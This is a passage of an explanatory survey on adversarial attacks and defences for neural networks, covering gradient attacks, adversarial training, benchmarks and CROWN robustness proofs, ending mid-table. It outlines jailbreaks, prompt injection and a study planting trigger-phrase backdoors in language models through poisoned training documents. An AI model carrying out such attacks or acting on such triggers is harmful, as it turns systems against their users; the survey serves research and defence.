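# Adversarial attacks on language models and other neural networks: attacks, defences, proofs of robustness, and the detection of machine-written text

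## What an adversarial attack is, and three questions that are often confused

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a neural network give a wrong or forbidden output by deliberately changing its input. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The familiar cases come from machine vision. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. A person looking at the same sign or face would not make these mistakes.

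Adversarial attacks are older than today's networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces early instances to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks, and the subject then grew quickly. The taxonomy counts more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024.

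### Networks, gradients and refusals

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns another list of numbers, the scores. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, takes the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28 image and returns ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that the layers multiply by and add.

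The gradient of a score with respect to the image is a list of 784 slopes, one for each pixel, which measure how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that right answers score higher. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, put this as an optimisation problem. Write F for the network, x for the input, y for the correct answer, δ for the change, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from a given answer. The attacker then looks for the δ that solves

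maximise L(F(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε, the budget, is the largest size allowed. One common measure, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, L0, is the number of pixels changed. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer and minimises the loss for that answer.

A language model is the same sort of function with a different input and output. The input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a score for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The model refuses when the tokens that open a refusal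 score higher than the tokens that open an answer, as they do after certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and to do this it has to change those scores.

Jain and colleagues write the jailbreak in the same form, as a search within the budget ε for the change that makes harmful content most likely. The formula fits text less well than images. A pixel can be made one per cent brighter, but a word such as "bank" can't be changed by one per cent. A chatbot's user also has no original prompt to stay close to and may type anything. Both differences matter a good deal for what attackers can compute and what anyone can prove.

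### What an attacker may do, and how to count success

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Calling a network "robust" is almost meaningless without one.

The perturbation region is the set of altered inputs that the attacker is allowed to use. For images, it is usually every image within a small distance ε of the original. This limit is mathematically convenient, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

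Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. An attacker with white-box access can see its weights and gradients. Black-box access only allows sending inputs and reading outputs. Cases in between are called grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. For image classifiers, having only black-box access is a mild handicap, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the real one, which works surprisingly often. White-box analysis is still useful to defenders because it tests the worst case.

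For language models, the list of plausible attackers is longer. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish, among others, a user who only sends prompts, an adversary who submits many queries and uses the replies to improve the attack, and an outsider who controls a web page or email that the model later processes. The same person can take all three roles at different times.

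The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, for which an attack works. These two shares can differ greatly. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each forbidden behaviour will succeed at least once on about 87 per cent of behaviours (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Comparing one study's 2 per cent with another's 87 per cent therefore does not show which model is easier to attack.

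Defences rest on two kinds of evidence. An empirical defence is supported by failed attempts to break it. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated perturbation region changes the output in a stated way. Most defences in use are empirical, and their record is poor. Vassilev and colleagues describe how two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how another team broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The original tests had mostly used weaker attackers, so the strength of an empirical defence depends on who has tried to break it and how hard they tried.

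### Three questions

One question is whether someone can find an input that makes a given network fail. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car that recognises road signs by camera. If one arrangement makes the car's classifier misread the sign, the answer is yes, even if nobody can explain why it worked. An afternoon of failed attempts, however, would leave the question almost entirely open.

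Can anyone prove that a given region contains no such input? Suppose a bank's app photographs cheques, and the bank wants to know that the app will still read a handwritten 7 as a 7 if poor lighting makes each pixel up to 2 per cent brighter or darker. Checking every possible image is infeasible, because even if each of 784 pixels could take only three values, there would be about 10³⁷⁴ images. A proof therefore has to cover the whole region at once. Let the margin be the score for 7 minus the highest score for any other digit. An attack is a single change δ in the region that makes the margin negative, and a certificate is a proof that the margin stays positive for every δ in the region.

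Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, while an incomplete one is faster but may end with neither. In practice, a complete verifier can run out of time. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) ran a complete verifier on 100 robustness questions about a small digit classifier with rounded weights. It proved robustness in 85 cases, found a counterexample in 13 and left 2 undecided.

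Did a machine write this text? A teacher who asks this about a suspiciously smooth essay wants to know where it came from. This doesn't require any network to have failed, because a chatbot that wrote a good essay on request did what its developers intended. There may be no attacker either, since a student who wrote every word can still fall under suspicion. A detector, a program that judges whether a machine produced a text, can miss machine-written text or wrongly flag an honest writer's work, and the second mistake matters as much as the first.

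People confuse finding an attack with proving that there is none because, for a fixed region, they are opposite answers to the same question. One successful attack in the region rules out a valid certificate for it, but a thousand failed attacks do not prove that no attack exists. A certificate also covers only its own region. The bank's proof about lighting does not cover a pen stroke added to the 7, and a proof about faint pixel noise does not cover stickers.

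The confusion about machine-written text comes largely from the word "detection". In the literature on attacks, it often means spotting adversarial examples before they reach a network, which is a different task from spotting text written by a chatbot. Text detectors can also be attacked, since many of them are neural networks. Deliberately changing a text to make such a detector fail is an adversarial attack in the ordinary sense.

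### Four groups of researchers

Andy Zou develops attacks on language models and trains models to withstand them. AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* profile, which accompanies an April 2025 article, describes him as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and co-founder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan AI, a security company. In 2023 he and his colleagues published an automated attack on chatbots. His adviser, Zico Kolter, has also worked on both attacks and defences. CMU credits him with early methods for building networks with guaranteed robustness and with the 2023 work on bypassing safeguards by optimisation. Zou's later work includes a large public contest on attacking AI agents, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists under March 2026.

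Huan Zhang, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, proves limits on a network's outputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which he wrote with four co-authors, introduced CROWN, a method that computes a distance from a given input within which no change can fool the network. According to his university profile, *Huan Zhang*, he led the winning team in the field's international verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. In the university's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, he describes verification as a way to formally guarantee that an AI system will produce correct outputs. This description is fair if it specifies which outputs and inputs the guarantee covers.

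*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) bounds a network's derivatives instead of its outputs. It aims to guarantee a limit on how quickly the scores can change as an image rotates, gains contrast or becomes foggier. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. It directly gives a certificate that small changes won't alter the answer. For example, if the margin is 0.3 and can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.03 alters the answer.

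Developers often compress and retrain networks, and a proof of robustness for the old weights does not cover the new ones. Shubham Ugare and colleagues reuse the work done on the old network to produce the new proof with less computation.

Laurel, Ugare and Zhang all study proofs of robustness, and only Zou's group works mainly on attacks. None of this work is meant to identify who or what wrote a text.

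"Zhang et al." could refer to several authors in this literature. When the name appears alongside Laurel and Ugare, the most natural reading is Huan Zhang, because both cite him, and Laurel and colleagues compare their tool at length with *RecurJac* (2018), a method he and two co-authors developed for bounding derivatives. This isn't certain, because Laurel and colleagues also cite Bohang Zhang, who works on certified robustness too.

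### Families of attack and defence

| Attack family | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small input changes | Alters an image or sound slightly, in the directions that hurt the network most | Gradients, many queries or a similar model |
| Optimised strings | Has a program search for text that makes a language model comply | Gradients, many queries or a similar model |
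| Ordinary-language jailbreaks | Rewords a forbidden request, for instance as role play or over several turns | A chat window |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in a page, email or file that a model will process for someone else | Control over that material |
| Poisoned training data | Plants examples so that the finished model misbehaves, often only after a trigger phrase | Control over a little of the training data |

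The meaning of "prompt injection" varies. In the narrow sense used in the table, an attacker puts instructions in material a model reads, to turn the model against its user's wishes. Natanzi and Tang call this "indirect" prompt injection. They use "prompt injection" alone for any case in which a system treats an attacker's content as instructions, which can include jailbreaks.

Poisoning differs from the other families because the attacker acts before the model exists. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). They planted documents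 in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it; with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage, and the same held when the team poisoned the later training stage so that a trigger unlocked harmful answers. However, gibberish is a mild form of misbehaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The study also included no models above 13 billion parameters, so a constant count for much larger models is an extrapolation.

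| Defence family | What the defender does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains the network on attacks paired with the right responses, or otherwise changes its weights to resist them | Often costs accuracy on ordinary inputs; the evidence is empirical |
| Filtering | Has a separate program check inputs and outputs and block some of them | An attacker can target the filter as well |
| System design | Restricts what the model can reach, and asks a person to approve risky actions | Reduces the damage; the model can still fail |
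| Certificates | Proves that no input in a stated region changes the output in a stated way | Heavy computation or lost accuracy; silent about inputs outside the region |

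## Image classifiers: gradient attacks and adversarial training

Two groups learned to compute adversarial examples in 2013. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, was studying how image classifiers behave very close to pictures they already recognise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give almost any answer, contrary to the natural expectation that the answer would stay the same.

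Their method was a search. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier answer l. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second grows as the network's output moves away from l. The weight c sets the balance between them, and the team tried different values of c until the classification changed.

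The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one test on AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, they altered photographs of different things so that the network labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65 per cent of the range from black to white.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than computed changes do. On handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where black to white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

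The changes also caused errors in other networks. Changes computed for one digit classifier made a second classifier, with smaller layers, misclassify 20.3 per cent of the images, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Changes computed for the second classifier made the first misclassify only 6.6 per cent, so the changes did not transfer reliably. But they also transferred between networks that had no training images in common, which makes it hard to attribute the problem to chance features of one training run.

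### One step along the gradient

The search was slow, and nobody knew why such changes existed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that also led to a much faster attack. The explanation begins with a model far simpler than a neural network.

Suppose a classifier computes the score for some wrong answer by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The best they can do is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, because then every pixel pushes the score up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by

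ε × m × n.

With 1,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel (one per cent of its range), the score changes by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. If the wrong answer trailed the right one by less than 1, the classifier now chooses the wrong answer.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each of 1,000 pixels randomly adds or subtracts 0.001, the score typically moves by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000). With 100,000 pixels, the deliberate change moves the score by 100 and the random one by about 0.3. A network can therefore tolerate heavy noise but still fail on a faint pattern, because the attacker has chosen the sign of every pixel's change.

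A neural network isn't linear, but close to a given image its loss may behave almost as if it were, with the gradient in the role of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, for which the formula is exact. Allowing pixel changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Changes of this size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

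They then added such images to the training set with the right labels, computing new ones as the weights changed. The error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (the error rate was 86.2 per cent with one type of noise and 90.4 with another), as one would expect from the arithmetic above. However, the 17.9 per cent was measured under the same one-step attack used in training, and stronger attacks exist.

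### Many steps, and training against them

If a network were exactly linear, one step would be the best possible attack within the budget. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case of PGD.

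Attacks on small colour photographs commonly use a budget ε of 8 and a step size α of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

1. Add a random change, within the budget, to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current image.
3. Move each pixel by 2, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone too far. A pixel that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so 109 becomes 108. This is the projection.
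5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all.

Madry and colleagues used this attack to define what a robust network should be. Write θ for the network's weights. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker seeks the inner maximum by looking for the worst change within the budget, and the developer seeks the outer minimum by choosing weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, a program alternates between the two, attacking each batch of training images with PGD and then adjusting the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images better.

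PGD finds a change to the input that raises the loss, but not necessarily the change that raises it most. Proving an upper bound on the inner maximum requires a method such as Huan Zhang's CROWN.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as normal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole.

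Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues finished training a network with either one or three attack steps per image. With one step, the network correctly classified 75.0 per cent of unaltered images and 50.6 per cent under a 20-step attack; with three steps, the figures were 73.0 and 52.5 per cent.

Papers on robust networks rarely report what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 published models. Between identical architectures, the robust version was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). These averages include old and weak models. Adversarial training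 also doesn't always reduce accuracy, since it made Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier slightly more accurate.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to stop PGD completely. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the attacker's gradient unreliable but did not remove the adversarial examples.

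Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the image. But a slightly larger change can still push many pixels to the next level and change the network's answer. An attacker can still use PGD by treating the rounding step as a smooth function, but only when computing the gradient.

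The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three types that Athalye and colleagues identified. Shattered gradients, as in the rounding example, are missing or wrong. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network, so the gradient changes with each computation, but an attacker can average it over many runs. Exploding and vanishing gradients often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, which makes the gradients too large or too small to be useful. Athalye and colleagues developed an attack for each type.

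Their paper also described warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, which is suspicious because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Other researchers turned five such signs into a checklist and treated passing it as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still appear strong because of obfuscated gradients.

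By 2020 most researchers accepted that a defence needs testing with adaptive attacks. It didn't help as much as one might hope. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, although the defences' own developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The developers had incentives to stop early, one suspects, but the paper's own diagnosis is technical: the evaluations were incomplete, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful fitting to each defence. (A later retest of language-model defences followed the same approach.)

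That conclusion may become outdated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write attacks that break published image defences. The task suits automation in one respect, because a program can check whether an attack worked by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists adversarial training among the few defences that kept any advantage under adaptive attack, but describes its performance as poor.

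### A standard test

Attacking every new defence carefully takes a lot of expert time, and researchers wanted a number they could compare across papers. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, so spoiled gradients don't stop it.

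*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Better attacks can only lower this figure, so it is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

RobustBench's use of a fixed test, AutoAttack, seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues. The organisers say on their website that a standard attack gives accurate estimates for most models if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of defence may enter. They also welcome adaptive attacks and record the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has found for each model. Their table supports both practices. For nearly all entries, later attacks have lowered the AutoAttack figure by a few hundredths of a point or not at all. But for a 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All,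 AutoAttack gave 18.5 per cent and more persistent attacks lowered it to 7.4. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 1.5 per cent, which is hardly better than no defence.

A different complaint is that the test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms spot AutoAttack's altered images almost perfectly at the usual budget, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of how well AutoAttack represents real attackers, but a weaker argument for relying on detectors, since an attacker who knows about a detector can design around it, and researchers had bypassed ten detectors that way. AutoAttack has remained the usual yardstick, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered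 the most reliable one.

### How robust the best classifiers are

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
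| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry on RobustBench, according to Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, which scores each model against the strongest known attack on it. Bunzel ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, at 75.28 per cent, because he uses only AutoAttack; a stronger attack has since reduced that model's accuracy to 73.10 per cent. The ImageNet figures do not show that larger photographs are easier to defend, because the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10.

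All the best results date from 2023 or 2024. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The ImageNet record came mainly from scale. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web, using about fifteen times the computation of the previous best. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, and used full-size images and a three-step attack only at the end. Robustness was still improving with more data when they stopped.

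Bartoldson and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula that predicts robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Its predictions level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates a long way from runs of around 10²¹ operations, and a better training method would change it.

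They also asked people to classify the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people, too, would score only about 90 per cent on the full test, because the attack had altered some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. One "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the people in the study. The network's answers on these images may be reasonable. So 100 per cent isn't a sensible target for this test, and a numerically small budget can allow a large change to a picture only 32 pixels wide.

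### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. On their account, developers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier, and in a space with thousands of dimensions many tiny effects add up. The main evidence is that FGSM works, because a single step based on the slopes at the original image would be a poor attack if those slopes stopped being a useful guide a short distance away.

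*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind FGSM. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the study computed exactly where the boundaries between pieces fall on the line from an image to its FGSM version. If the assumption were strictly true, both images would lie on the same piece. They didn't, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more boundaries than a random one. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. I think a weaker version survives, because FGSM only needs most slopes to keep their sign across the boundaries. But linearity can't fully explain these attacks, because PGD's advantage over FGSM also has to come from the changes in slope.

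Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019, based on the training data. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that do help predict the class but that people don't notice or use. A network trained only for accuracy learns every pattern that helps, including those that a tiny change can erase or reverse. On this view, an adversarial example is a picture in which the attacker has changed the faint patterns and left the obvious ones alone.

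In their best-known experiment, they used a gradient attack to alter each training photograph slightly so that a network would favour some other class, then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, almost every label in the new dataset is wrong. For example, a dog with a faint added pattern is labelled "cat". A new network trained on this dataset alone did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The added pattern was the only connection between the pictures and their new labels, so the pattern added for "cat" must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

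This account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on different photographs of the same things would learn the same faint patterns. It also explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, because the training makes a network stop using cues that are fragile but informative.

If it is right, one might expect robust networks to resemble human vision more closely, but the evidence is mixed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments that fit this expectation, in which images altered to fool a network also fooled people more easily if the network had first been made robust. But Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied robust ImageNet classifiers and reached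 the conclusion in its title, so a network can evidently stop relying on fragile cues without coming to rely on the ones people use.

Fragile patterns can't be the only cause either. The LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones, yet the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, cutting inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Some points on the spheres were therefore misclassified, and although they were too rare for random testing to find, a deliberate search could find them. Fragile patterns can't explain these errors, because the only cue in the dataset was the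 distance from the centre, which was perfectly reliable.

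## Huan Zhang's CROWN: proving that no attack exists in a region

A deliberate search can find errors that random testing misses, as it did with the two spheres, but it can also miss errors. A proof that no attack exists requires a guaranteed limit on what the network can output anywhere in the region. Huan Zhang's CROWN computes such a limit quickly enough for networks with thousands of neurons, and the best verifiers of 2026 still rely on the same principle.

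### The problem, and why it is hard

Write m(x) for the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of one rival. The verifier has to settle whether

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where x₀ is the original image. This amounts to finding the smallest value of m in the region. The bank's handwritten 7 has nine rivals, so it raises nine such questions.

If the network were linear, one line of arithmetic would show whether an attack exists in the region. Activation functions make it nonlinear. A neuron adds up the weighted values of the previous layer, plus a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. The most common one is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which neurons are "on" (have a positive sum) and which are "off", the network is linear. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off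 patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a region contains an adversarial example is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed example is a quick way to check it. But a method that always quickly decided whether one exists could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that turns such puzzles into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. In one such translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition above becomes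 the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out in-between values, the network also adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

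Early complete verifiers were slow even on tiny networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, reports that the 2017 tool Reluplex could take several hours to verify one input to a network of 300 neurons.

CROWN gives up completeness for speed. It computes a lower bound on the minimum margin in the region. If that bound is positive, the region contains no attack, but if it is negative, the region may or may not contain one.

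### Two straight lines around each neuron

Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between l and u when the input stays in the region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. Only a neuron with l below 0 and u above 0, an unstable neuron, needs an approximation. CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with a anywhere from 0 to 1.

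The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a freely chosen slope a.

To find an upper limit on an output f, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of those outputs with one of its lines. Where the weight is positive, use the upper line. Where it is negative, use the lower line, because a negative weight turns a low value into a high f.
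3. The limit is now a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute these and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input x is left.

The result is a linear function, f(x) ≤ Λ·x + c, with one slope in Λ for each input. Its highest value in the region has a closed form:

f(x) ≤ ε‖Λ‖_q + Λ·x₀ + c, where c = Σₖ Λ⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Δ⁽ᵏ⁾).

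Here Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the slopes collected on the way back to layer k, b⁽ᵏ⁾ the biases of that layer, and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ the shifts of its lines (−l for an upper line, 0 for a lower one). If the region is defined by the Lₚ norm, then q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the L∞ norm, q is 1 and ‖Λ‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum in their attack on a linear classifier, and here it is applied to a linear upper bound on the network's output.

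CROWN computes the ranges l and u for the hidden neurons by first running the same procedure on each earlier layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. To find how far from an image the guarantee holds, CROWN tries a distance, increases it if the margin's lower limit is positive, decreases it if not, and repeats.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, had to give both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh by using tangents and chords as the two lines, which takes about 20 per cent more computation.

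Zhang and his co-authors compared the average distances that the two methods could guarantee over 100 test images. CROWN's were 19 to 21 per cent larger on a four-layer digit classifier and 26 per cent larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. It took about a minute on a single processor core for networks with over 10,000 neurons. The guaranteed distances were still small. On the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN raised the average L∞ distance from 0.00134 to 0.00169. If the range from black to white is 1, the larger figure is less than half of one brightness level out of 255, whereas the usual attack budget is 8 levels.

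### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the network is safe as long as f stays below 2.5. Call the two sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2 to 2.

The crudest method tracks only these ranges. Each ReLU is at most 2, so f ≤ 4. This bound is far too high, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Tracking only ranges ignores the fact that both neurons share the same inputs.

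CROWN keeps some of that information. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + 1, and adding the two gives

f ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel. In the closed form, x₀ is (0, 0), ε is 1, Λ is (1, 0) and c is 2, which again gives 3.

The true maximum is 2. When both sums are positive, f is 2x₁, and when only one is positive, f equals that sum. Both are at most 2. So the network is safe, but CROWN by itself can't prove it. The error comes from the lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" through severe overapproximation but work well in practice.

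### Branch and bound

The remedy is to split the problem into pieces in which some neurons no longer need approximating. In the example, we can split on the sign of z₁.

| Piece | What f becomes | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
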